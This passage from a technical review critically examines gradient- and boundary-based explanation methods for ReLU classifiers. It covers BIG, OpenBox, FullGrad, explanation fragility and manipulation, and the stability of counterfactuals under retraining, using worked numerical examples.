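With random signs, p is ½ and the score is 0.33, the same as the plain map's. A map with p = 0.61 would match BIG's 0.38 even if it had no tendency to pick out the object. A map that gave every pixel a positive score would be useless, but it would get 0.50 and beat every method in the table. The true sizes of the boxes vary, and positive scores don't always help. For example, integrated gradients had a higher positive share in the robust network than in the standard one, but no better localisation. Still, a gain of 0.05 is weak evidence that BIG finds the object.

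Energy is a fairer measure, since a uniformly positive map scores only the fraction of the image that the box covers. On the standard network, BIG scores 0.54, better than the plain map's 0.47 but no better than SmoothGrad's 0.55. On the robust network, BIG is clearly ahead, with 0.74 against 0.60 for the plain map. Part of this lead could come from the squares in the formula. If the gradient were uniformly 1.5 times as large inside a box that covers half the image, the plain map would score 0.60 and its square 0.69. Scoring the squared saliency map would be a simple way to separate this effect from any benefit of using the boundary.

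### Does a closer boundary point help?

On the standard ImageNet inputs, the boundary-based saliency map and the plain map have the same average localisation score to two decimals, so they differ by less than 0.01. The boundary search failed on 27.9% of these inputs, and the boundary-based maps for those used substitute points. If the failed inputs scored the same under both methods, any average improvement on the other 72.1% was less than 0.014. The improvement could be larger only if the substitute points made the explanations worse than the plain map.

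Wang and colleagues also ran BIG with boundary points from projected gradient descent (PGD) alone. For the standard network, this changed none of the four scores, as expected, since the other attacks had hardly reduced the distance. For the robust network, PGD's boundary points were farther away on average, but BIG did slightly better with them. Energy rose from 0.74 to 0.76 and positive share from 0.92 to 0.96. Wang and colleagues suggest that PGD may approximate the closest boundary better in a robust network, but the distances they measured contradict this. BIG's results therefore don't seem to depend on finding the nearest boundary point, although the method was designed to use it.

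AGI's results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that using more boundaries gives better explanations. AGI targets several classes but did worse than BIG on every measure in the standard network. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its twisted paths. The two methods differ in the path, the target classes and the number of boundaries, so we can't tell which matters from this comparison. A more direct test would average the margin gradients at the nearest boundary points of several rival classes.

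### Alignment and localisation

The authors also checked whether images with better-aligned gradients have better-localised maps. They measured alignment as the negative Euclidean distance between an image's plain and boundary-based maps, so higher values mean better alignment, and correlated it with the plain map's scores. In the standard network, the correlations were 0.40 with localisation, 0.46 with energy, −0.19 with positive share and 0.07 with concentration. The first two are moderate, and alignment would account for about 16% of the variation between images in localisation and 21% in energy.

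The size of the object could produce the same pattern. Even a random map gets higher localisation and energy scores when the box is larger, while its positive share stays the same. If the network is also more stable on images with large objects, the two maps will be closer together on those images, and alignment will correlate with exactly the two measures that depend on box size. Comparing images with boxes of similar size would test this. The distance between the maps also depends on their lengths, as in the comparison of standard and robust networks, so some maps may count as better aligned partly because they are shorter.

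### What a box can show

Wang and colleagues chose boxes over the usual tests of faithfulness because they wanted to know whether the network associates the right features with the label. Measures such as infidelity mainly test whether a method distributes the output score correctly among the features. Boxes also divide the pixels clearly, if roughly, into relevant and irrelevant ones.

But a bounding box marks where a person sees the object, which may differ from what the network used. If a network recognises golf balls by the grass around them, a faithful map should highlight the grass, and it would get a low localisation score. The comparison also leaves out Grad-CAM and related methods, which enlarge a coarse map from a late layer. The authors note that these methods usually localise objects better than gradient methods do, but consider them less faithful to the network's local behaviour.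 Good localisation therefore isn't enough to show that BIG is faithful.

One of their smaller tests comes closer to measuring what the network relied on. The network predicted "Labrador retriever" for an image of a black dog and a white dog. BIG gave most of the weight to the black dog, while integrated gradients with a black baseline also credited the white one. Removing the black dog changed the prediction to "English foxhound", but removing the white dog did not change it. This is good evidence for BIG on that image, and repeating the test on many images would be more informative than the boxes.

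BIG also passed a sanity check that replaces the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output. The ranking of the pixels changed as more layers became random, so the map depends on what the network has learned and doesn't merely trace edges in the image. However, the check doesn't show that the map describes the boundary.

### Later criticism of BIG

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *MFABA* that BIG's straight path limits its performance and that its boundary search takes too long. Their method computes the explanation by reusing the gradients from an untargeted attack, which typically needs 3 to 10 steps. For each step, a feature's score is the distance it moved times the average of its loss gradients at the start and end of the step. Zhu and colleagues derive this formula from a second-order Taylor expansion, but it is the trapezoid rule for an integral along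 a path, which Wang and colleagues also used to compute BIG. From (0, 0) in the example network, the attack would stall at x₁ = 1, as AGI's does. *ABE* (2025) finds that AGI and MFABA explore too narrow a range of paths.

They also object to the choice of score. Suppose an attack changes the logits of classes A, B and C from (0.4, 0.5, 0.55) to (0.5, 0.65, 0.6). The prediction switches from C to B even though C's logit rises. BIG's scores for C would then add up to −0.05, as though the original image supported C less than the boundary image does. Zhu and colleagues solve this by using C's softmax probability, which falls from 0.356 to 0.338. The margin between C and B would also work, because it falls from 0.05 to −0.05 and its gradient is normal to the boundary that the attack crossed.

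The two groups disagree about whether a straight or a curved path is better, and each tested its own method against competing ones. There may be no general answer. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) recounts that Pan and colleagues had already pointed out that the path isn't unique and that one path may not be sufficient.

### Softening the activation pattern

A more recent approach needs neither an attack nor noise. Satkiewicz (2025), in *Tapping Into the Black Box*, leaves the network's predictions alone and changes only the backward pass. In place of the usual 1 or 0 for each neuron, Satkiewicz multiplies by

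1 / (1 + exp(−z/T))

where z is the neuron's pre-activation and T, the temperature, is 0.3. A neuron that is only just off then still contributes almost half of its normal, and one that is only just on loses almost half. The result, the excitation pullback, takes a single backward pass.

At (0, 0), the first neuron's factor is almost exactly 1. The other two neurons have z = −1 and a factor of 0.034, so the pullback is (−0.966, −0.138). The pullback is 68 degrees from the true normal, a small improvement on 76. A higher temperature would reduce the angle further, to 48 degrees at T = 0.5 and 20 degrees at T = 1.

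With one hidden layer, this method is nearly the same as SmoothGrad. Under Gaussian noise, neuron k is on with probability Φ(zₖ/(σ‖uₖ‖)), where Φ is the normal distribution function. Using this probability as the factor gives exactly the SmoothGrad average without sampling. Satkiewicz mentions Φ as an alternative to the sigmoid. In deeper networks the two methods differ, because the neurons along a path don't switch independently under noise.

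A fixed temperature makes the explanation depend on how the network is written. If we multiply the third neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its output weight by 10, the example network computes the same function. But z is now −10, the factor is practically zero, and the pullback is 76 degrees off again. If we instead divide the incoming weights and bias by 10 and multiply the output weight by 10, the angle is 16 degrees. SmoothGrad gives the same answer in all three cases, because its σ sets the size of changes to the input. This dependence may be relevant to Satkiewicz's report that the pullbacks were harder to get right with a newer set of ResNet50 weights, possibly because its pre-activations are distributed differently.

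Satkiewicz makes the bolder claim that a pattern of strongly active paths forms early in training and stays stable, so that the network comes to approximate a linear model on a fixed set of features. This would explain why the method should work, because the plain gradient would be a noisy version of that model's gradient and the pullback a less noisy one. Even if the claim is true, the pullback describes the implicit linear model's boundary, which may differ from the network's actual decision boundary. The experiments use only fully trained networks, so they don't test whether the pattern forms early.

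The evidence in the first version is visual. For ResNet50 and two other convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, the pullbacks show recognisable parts of objects, and following them for a few steps adds features of the target class to the image. The main objection is that saliency maps have often looked convincing without being faithful. The steps also go far beyond the distance to a boundary. With pixel values between −1 and 1, each step has a length of 20, up to a total of 100. On this scale, the attacks of Wang and colleagues changed a standard ResNet50's prediction at an average distance of about 1.1, so the total is roughly 90 times the distance to a boundary.

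A later version, *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, adds measurements on 1,000 ImageNet images. One of these, faithfulness correlation, measures whether removing pixels with higher scores changes the output more. For the convolutional network VGG, it was 0.457 for the plain gradient, 0.513 for SmoothGrad and 0.606 for the softened version. The softened map also changed much less under small changes to the image, with a sensitivity of 0.212 instead of 0.898. For a vision transformer, faithfulness correlation rose only from 0.105 to 0.119, a negligible gain given a spread of about 0.33, and sensitivity got slightly worse. The VGG results support the claim that softening removes noise from the gradient better than the pictures do. But a map can predict the effect of removing pixels without being normal to the nearest boundary, so the angle between the map and the boundary's normal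 would have to be measured separately.

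## When do local linear regions mislead explanations?

Inside an input's home region, the network is a linear classifier. The classifier's weights and constant term, together with the region's facets, describe exactly what the network does there. This is the best argument for explaining predictions by linear regions, and Chu and colleagues' OpenBox method explains them this way.

### The exact classifier of a region

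OpenBox runs every training input through the network and records its activation pattern. For each new pattern, it computes and stores the corresponding region's affine map and the inequalities that define the region. To explain the predicted class, it shows the weights of the region's classifier, which are the saliency map of the logit. It also shows the normals of the region's facets to explain why the input lies in that region. Chu and colleagues want explanations to be exact (mathematically equivalent to the network) and consistent (similar for similar inputs), and they claim both properties for OpenBox.

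They tested it on two pairs of classes from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. One pair was ankle boots and bags, the other coats and pullovers. Their networks had ten hidden neurons, which allow 1,024 patterns, but only 78 patterns occurred for boots and bags and 23 for coats and pullovers. For boots and bags, the maps clearly highlighted parts such as the ankle and heel. For coats and pullovers they were cluttered, but training with non-negative, sparse weights made them clearer with almost no loss of accuracy.

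On 600 test images from each pair, OpenBox reproduced the network's predicted probabilities perfectly, which was guaranteed because its classifier for each image is the network's own formula at that image. LIME, which fits a simple model to altered copies of an input, did worse and sometimes returned values outside the range from 0 to 1. A harder test would be to use the classifier from one input to predict the network's output at another. At (0, 0) in the example network, OpenBox would return the margin 2 − x₁, which is exact throughout the linear region containing that point but gives 2 at (0, 2), where the true margin is −2.

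The facets show where the formula stops applying, so a reader who sees only the weights gets no warning of the phantom boundary. Chu and colleagues discuss regions that contain no decision boundary, and say that the classifiers in these regions capture the common features of the class found there. This can't always be true, because in the example network the margin is constant where x₁ is above 1 and x₂ is below 1, so that region's classifier has only zero weights and captures no features.

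The consistency of OpenBox depends on how many inputs share a region. For about half of the test images, the image and its nearest neighbour had identical explanations, and LIME was less consistent throughout. This result depends heavily on the network's small size. Suppose each of its ten neurons independently has the same chance of separating an image from its neighbour. For half of the pairs to share a region, that chance must be about 6.7%. With 650 neurons and the same chance per neuron, the fraction of pairs sharing a region would be ½ to the power of 65, or practically zero. In the MNIST network that Lee and colleagues trained in the standard way, each of the 10,000 test images had its own region, so OpenBox's guarantee of identical explanations within a region would not apply to any pair of them.

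At the other extreme, one region of the sparse network for coats and pullovers held 7,874 of the 8,000 training images, and its linear classifier was right for 89.4% of them. That classifier would be right for 88.0% of all 8,000 images even if it got the other 126 wrong. Ordinary logistic regression, which is also linear, reached only 84.7%. Most of the network's advantage must therefore come from finding a better linear classifier, with little help from the other regions. Chu and colleagues instead compare the result to "divide and conquer", in which the network sets aside a few difficult images so that a linear classifier can separate the rest.

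In another test on the sparse networks, Chu and colleagues set the highest-weighted pixels to zero. This changed the prediction more when the weights came from OpenBox than when they came from LIME. Since nearly all the training images shared one region, the result is good evidence for OpenBox on networks that are almost linear, but we can infer little from it about networks in which the same change would cross many facets.

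### Different maps for the same prediction

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for small changes to an image that alter its saliency map as much as possible without changing the predicted class. A gradient search for such changes needs second derivatives, which are zero inside a linear region, so they replaced ReLU with softplus during the search and tested the resulting images on the original network. In one example, the search moved the highlighted area from a truck to the cloud above it.

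Random noise also had a large effect. Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel of 512 ImageNet images by 8, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 255. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The top ranks are very sensitive, so such a low overlap does not mean that the maps changed almost completely. If the entries of the two maps followed a joint normal distribution, an overlap of 30% among the top 2% of pixels would correspond to an angle of about 43 degrees between them. They also report that the noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps.

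The noise was also large compared with the distance to the boundary. With pixel values rescaled to between 0 and 1, it moves a 224 by 224 colour image a Euclidean distance of about 12. Wang and colleagues' attacks changed the predicted class of a standard ResNet50 at an average distance of about 0.55. The networks are different, but the comparison shows that a gradient could be stable all the way to the nearest boundary and still change a lot under this noise.

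Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made the map match a target of their choice, such as the map of a different image. Their search minimised

‖h(x′) − t‖² + γ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

where h is the map, t is the target, f is the network's output and γ sets how strongly the search penalises changes in the output. They attacked six explanation methods on the convolutional network VGG16, with 100 images for each. The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets, every predicted class stayed the same, and the median change in the output was about 0.001.

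The example network allows an exact version of this manipulation. Moving from (0, 0.99) to (−0.04, 1.01) leaves the margin at exactly 2 but turns the saliency map by 76 degrees, from (−1, 0) to (−1, −4). Both inputs lie on the level set where the margin is 2. The gradient is normal to this set, so it turns where the set bends, at the facet x₂ = 1.

Dombrowski and colleagues use this idea to derive a bound for softplus networks. Moving along a level set changes the gradient's direction by at most βC times the distance moved, where C depends on the weights and β controls how closely softplus approximates ReLU. The bound grows without limit as β grows, so it doesn't constrain the ReLU network itself. It does suggest a defence: keep the original network for predictions, but compute the explanation on a copy that uses softplus with β around 1. This recovered the original maps from manipulated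 images, and the smoothed maps were also harder to manipulate directly. In a network with one hidden layer, the smoothed map equals Satkiewicz's pullback with temperature 1/β.

However, an explanation can change abruptly and still be correct. Consider a classifier with margin min(x₁, x₂) − ½. At (1, 1.01) the map is (1, 0) and the nearest boundary lies at x₁ = ½, while at (1.01, 1) the map is (0, 1) and the nearest boundary lies at x₂ = ½. The inputs are almost identical and their maps are perpendicular, yet both maps are correct. In the manipulated pair from the example network, by contrast, the nearest boundary is practically the same for both inputs, so one of the maps must be wrong. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that each map correctly gives the network's sensitivity at its own input. Neither group located the nearest boundary before and after the change, so we can't tell from their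 experiments how often a changed map reflects a change in the nearest boundary.

### The missing offset

In the home region the margin is w·x + b, and the saliency map contains only w. Two inputs in the same region therefore have the same map, even if their distances from the boundary differ. In the example network, (0.5, 1.1) and (0.5, 1.25) both have the map (−1, −4), but the first is 0.27 from the boundary and the second is 0.12. Changing the constant 7 in the margin's formula would move the boundary without changing the map at any input.

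Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, argue that no saliency map can fully solve this problem. They consider two properties:

- **Weak dependence** means that the map is constant within each linear region and depends only on that region's weights and offset.
- **Completeness** means that one can recover the network's output from the map and the input.

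With d features, a map that satisfies weak dependence is a single list of d numbers for the whole region. If it is also complete, this list must determine the output everywhere in the region, which means it must determine both w and b. These are d + 1 numbers, so a list of d numbers can't generally hold them. (Strictly speaking, this also requires the map to vary continuously with w and b. Otherwise, one could store two numbers in one by interleaving their digits, though nobody could read such a map.)

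The plain gradient satisfies weak dependence but isn't complete, while the reverse is true of integrated gradients, which is complete relative to its baseline. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the violation of weak dependence with a function that has jumps, which no ReLU network can compute, but the violation also occurs in the example network. With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives the scores (−0.5, −0.4) at (0.5, 1.1) and (−0.5, −1) at (0.5, 1.25). Feature 1 has the larger score in magnitude at the first input and feature 2 at the second, although both inputs have the same margin formula and the same nearest boundary segment.

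Srinivas and Fleuret propose to give scores to the biases as well as the features. For a ReLU network,

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ + Σₖ bₖ·∂f/∂bₖ

where the second sum runs over all the biases in the network. At (0, 1.25) in the example network, the features contribute −5, the output constant 7, the first neuron's bias −5 and the third neuron's bias 4, which add up to the margin of 1. At (0, 0) the features contribute nothing, and the margin of 2 comes from the output constant and the first neuron's bias. The third neuron is off and also contributes nothing, so the scores account for the entire margin and still miss the neuron that matters most for the nearest boundary.

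For convolutional networks, they combine all the scores into a single image, called FullGrad. They report that it beat competing methods in two pixel-removal tests, one of which retrains the network afterwards. But FullGrad has only one number per pixel, so by their own argument it can't generally have both properties, and they describe it as approximate. A simpler way to show how close the boundary is would be to report the margin m alongside the gradient w. These two values give the offset, m − w·x, and the linear estimate of the distance, which has known errors.

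### Features that only cancel noise

Even the correct normal can mislead a reader who assumes that a feature with a large weight carries information about the class. Let y be the class, 1 or −1, and let n be noise unrelated to it. Suppose the features are x₁ = y − n and x₂ = n, as in an example from the brain-imaging study *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*. Their sum is y, so a linear classifier with margin x₁ + x₂ is always right. Its saliency map is (1, 1), which gives both features equal weight, though x₂ alone contains no information about the class.

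The map describes the classifier correctly. At (1, 0), the shortest step to the boundary is (−½, −½), and lowering x₂ alone by more than 1 also changes the class. The classifier uses x₂ to remove the noise from x₁, so it would be a mistake to conclude that x₂ differs between the classes.

The noise need not cancel perfectly for this to happen. Suppose x₁ averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, x₂ averages 0 in both, and both features have normally distributed noise with variance 1 and correlation c. The best linear classifier then has weights proportional to (1, −c). With c = 0.8, adding x₂ raises the accuracy from 84% to 95%, and its weight is 80% as large as that of x₁. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) studies a similar two-feature problem, in which the noise-cancelling feature is called a suppressor variable, and derives exact formulas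 for the output of popular explanation methods. Many of these methods give importance to the suppressor, but some that account for the correlation do not.

Haufe and colleagues proposed a correction for linear models in 2014, which researchers now use when they decode brain signals. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it because raw weights often fall on sources that contain no relevant signal and only cancel correlated noise. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses it to find out which areas of the cortex contributed to a speech decoder. For a single output, the formula is

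a = Σₓw / Var(w·x)

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the features. Each entry of a is the covariance between one feature and the classifier's output, divided by the variance of the output. In the example with perfect cancellation and equally common classes, a is (1, 0), so the noise feature gets no weight.

But the correction describes the data and can be wrong about the classifier. If we add a third feature that equals y and give it a weight of zero, the correction gives it a score of 1, although the classifier ignores it. The correction is also hard to apply to a single region of a ReLU network. The weights w belong to that region, so the covariance should come from inputs in the same region, and a region that holds only one image has no covariance to measure. We could calculate the covariance over the whole data set instead, but this would rank the features in general and not explain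 the individual prediction.

### Boundaries that move after retraining

An explanation may also describe a boundary that exists in only one version of the network. Black and colleagues studied this with counterfactual examples, which are inputs similar to the original that the network assigns to a different, desired class. For a rejected loan application, one might be the same application with a higher income. If the lender retrains its network before the applicant reapplies, the new network may reject the improved application too.

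They used six data sets, with records of loans, medical measurements and drug doses. For each, they found counterfactuals for one network and tested them on retrained versions, 100 with one random training record removed and another 100 with a different random seed. The table shows how often the retrained networks gave a counterfactual a different class. In each pair, the first figure is for a method that tries to minimise the Euclidean distance, and the second is for Stable Neighbor Search, the repair that Black and colleagues propose.

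| Data | Failures, one record removed | Failures, new seed | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 36%, 0% | 56%, 6% | 4.49, 6.23 |
| Seizures | 64%, 2% | 77%, 13% | 8.23, 9.60 |
| Cardiotocography | 48%, 0% | 49%, 0% | 0.06, 0.21 |
| Warfarin doses | 35%, 0% | 30%, 0% | 0.54, 0.90 |
| Home-equity credit | 55%, 0% | 61%, 0% | 0.11, 1.71 |
| Taiwanese credit | 27%, 0% | 72%, 4% | 2.65, 4.68 |

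Even small shifts in the boundary can produce a failure rate near 50%. A counterfactual that only just crosses the boundary fails if the boundary shifts slightly past it. If shifts in either direction are equally likely, it will fail in about half of the retrained networks. In the example network, (0.36, 1.42) is a counterfactual for (0, 0), but raising the output constant from 7 to 7.1 puts it back in class A without changing the boundary's normal. Failure rates well above 50% are more worrying because they suggest that the counterfactuals lie in small pockets that training rarely reproduces. With projected gradient descent, 94% of the counterfactuals for the seizure data failed.

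These experiments don't measure the nearest boundary very precisely either. On four of the six data sets, projected gradient descent found closer counterfactuals on average than the method in the table. On German credit, for example, its average distance was 1.02, compared with 4.49 for the method in the table.

One might expect a more distant counterfactual to be safer. Black and colleagues prove that in a network with one hidden layer, moving away from one piece of the boundary can bring an input closer to another. In their data, distance explained at most 17% of the variation in failure rates, and 6% or less in five of the six data sets. Stable Neighbor Search therefore uses a different criterion. Starting from an existing counterfactual, it searches within a fixed radius for the point x′ that maximises

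∫₀¹ σ(t·x′) dt

where σ is the predicted probability of the desired class. This is the average probability along the line from the zero vector to x′.

This criterion comes from a theorem about retraining only the last layer, which suggests that a counterfactual is safer where the network is confident and its output changes slowly. The integral is higher when the network is confident, but a high average doesn't guarantee slow change, since the probability could jump to nearly 1 close to the zero vector and stay there. The experiments are strong evidence that the method works, but not that slow change is the reason. The method can also produce counterfactuals much farther from the original input. For home-equity credit, the average distance rose by a factor of about 15.

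### Which boundary should an explanation describe?

The gradient in the linear region containing the input is the right tool for predicting the effect of a tiny change, and it takes only one backward pass to compute. The nearest decision boundary is more useful for finding the smallest change that alters the class. But as Black and colleagues note, finding that boundary is mathematically the same problem as finding an adversarial example. For an image, the result may be invisible noise, which is a poor explanation for a person even if it is correct for the network.

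A third option is to use the boundary crossed on the way to a realistic counterfactual. Suppose that the two features of the example network are always equal in real data. From (0, 0), the class then changes at (1.25, 1.25), where the normal is (0, −4), which differs from both the gradient at (0, 0) and the normal at the nearest boundary point. Black and colleagues' comparison included a method by Pawelczyk and co-authors that uses an autoencoder trained on the data to look for realistic counterfactuals. After retraining with new seeds, 1% to 35% of these counterfactuals failed, compared with 30% to 77% for the Euclidean method. This suggests that realistic counterfactuals depend less on the random details of one training run. But the explanation then depends on the autoencoder as well as the classifier, and errors in either can make it wrong.

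*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* proposes reporting all the constraints behind a decision. To answer a "why" question, its method combines the inequalities of the home region with the condition that the predicted class wins, then removes any inequality implied by the others. At (0, 0), the condition for class A is x₁ < 2. Since x₁ ≤ 1 throughout the region, the method removes this condition, and with it the phantom boundary, as redundant. The remaining inequalities give the answer that x₁ lies between −5 and 1 and x₂ is at most 1.

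This answer guarantees class A, which no saliency map does. The paper calls it minimally complete, but that is true only as a description of the region, because the network predicts A whenever x₂ is at most 1, and the limits on x₁ do not affect the class. The answers can also be very long. For a fully connected MNIST network with 650 hidden neurons, an answer could contain up to 659 inequalities with 784 weights each, or over half a million numbers.

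For inputs with few features, the paper suggests also giving the range of each feature. The ranges are shorter to state, but they don't guarantee that an input within them belongs to the class. For example, in the neighbouring region above x₂ = 1, the class A inputs have x₁ between −5 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2.75. The input (1, 2.5) is within both ranges but belongs to class B.

To answer a "why not" question, the method looks for the other class in the home region, then in regions whose patterns differ by one neuron, then by two, and so on. It reports the constraints that changed. For (0, 0) and class B, it finds that the third neuron must switch on, so the answer is that x₂ is not above 1. The gradient doesn't contain this useful information, but raising x₂ above 1 isn't enough to reach B, since (0, 1.01) is still in class A.

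The boundary that can be reached by switching the fewest neurons may not be the nearest one. In the one-feature network with margin 3 − ReLU(t) − 10·ReLU(−t), the home region of t = 0.1 contains the boundary at t = 3. The method would stop there and miss the much closer boundary at t = −0.3. The paper presents no tests with users and acknowledges that the method's answers may not satisfy them.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, take the whole input space into account. They first criticise the usual practice of choosing explanation methods by axioms such as completeness. They prove that, for a smooth function, three common axioms and a continuity condition force the scores to be close to the gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and the baseline, with an error at most proportional to the largest second derivative. They suggest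 extending this result to ReLU networks by smoothing them slightly. But the second derivative at a facet grows without limit as the smoothing gets weaker, so the bound becomes useless for ReLU networks.

Their alternative starts with very simple functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. They choose scores for these and build up every continuous function from such boxes. They require the scores to be linear in the function and to change little when the function changes little everywhere. By a classical theorem, any such method is a weighted integral of the function over the input space. For a ReLU network, this becomes a sum over all the linear regions P:

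score of feature j = Σ μⱼ(P)·(w_P·c_P + b_P)

where μⱼ(P) is the weight of region P for feature j, and c_P is the region's centre of mass under that weighting. Unlike the gradient, this formula includes the offsets b_P. The plain gradient doesn't meet their second requirement, because adding a tiny but steep zigzag to a function barely changes its values and can change its gradient completely. Their framework therefore rules out explaining a prediction by the home region's gradient.

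One choice of weights scores each feature by the average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary. If both features of the example network range from 0 to 2, the average margin is 0.25 overall, 1 when x₁ is fixed at 0, and 1.25 when x₂ is fixed at 0. By this measure, x₂ = 0 supports class A more than x₁ = 0 does, although the gradient at (0, 0) gives x₂ no weight. If the features range only from 0 to 1, the third neuron never switches on, and fixing x₂ at 0 doesn't change the average. Taimeskhanov and Garreau leave the choice of weights to the user, who must decide which parts of the input space, and so which boundaries, the explanation should take into account.
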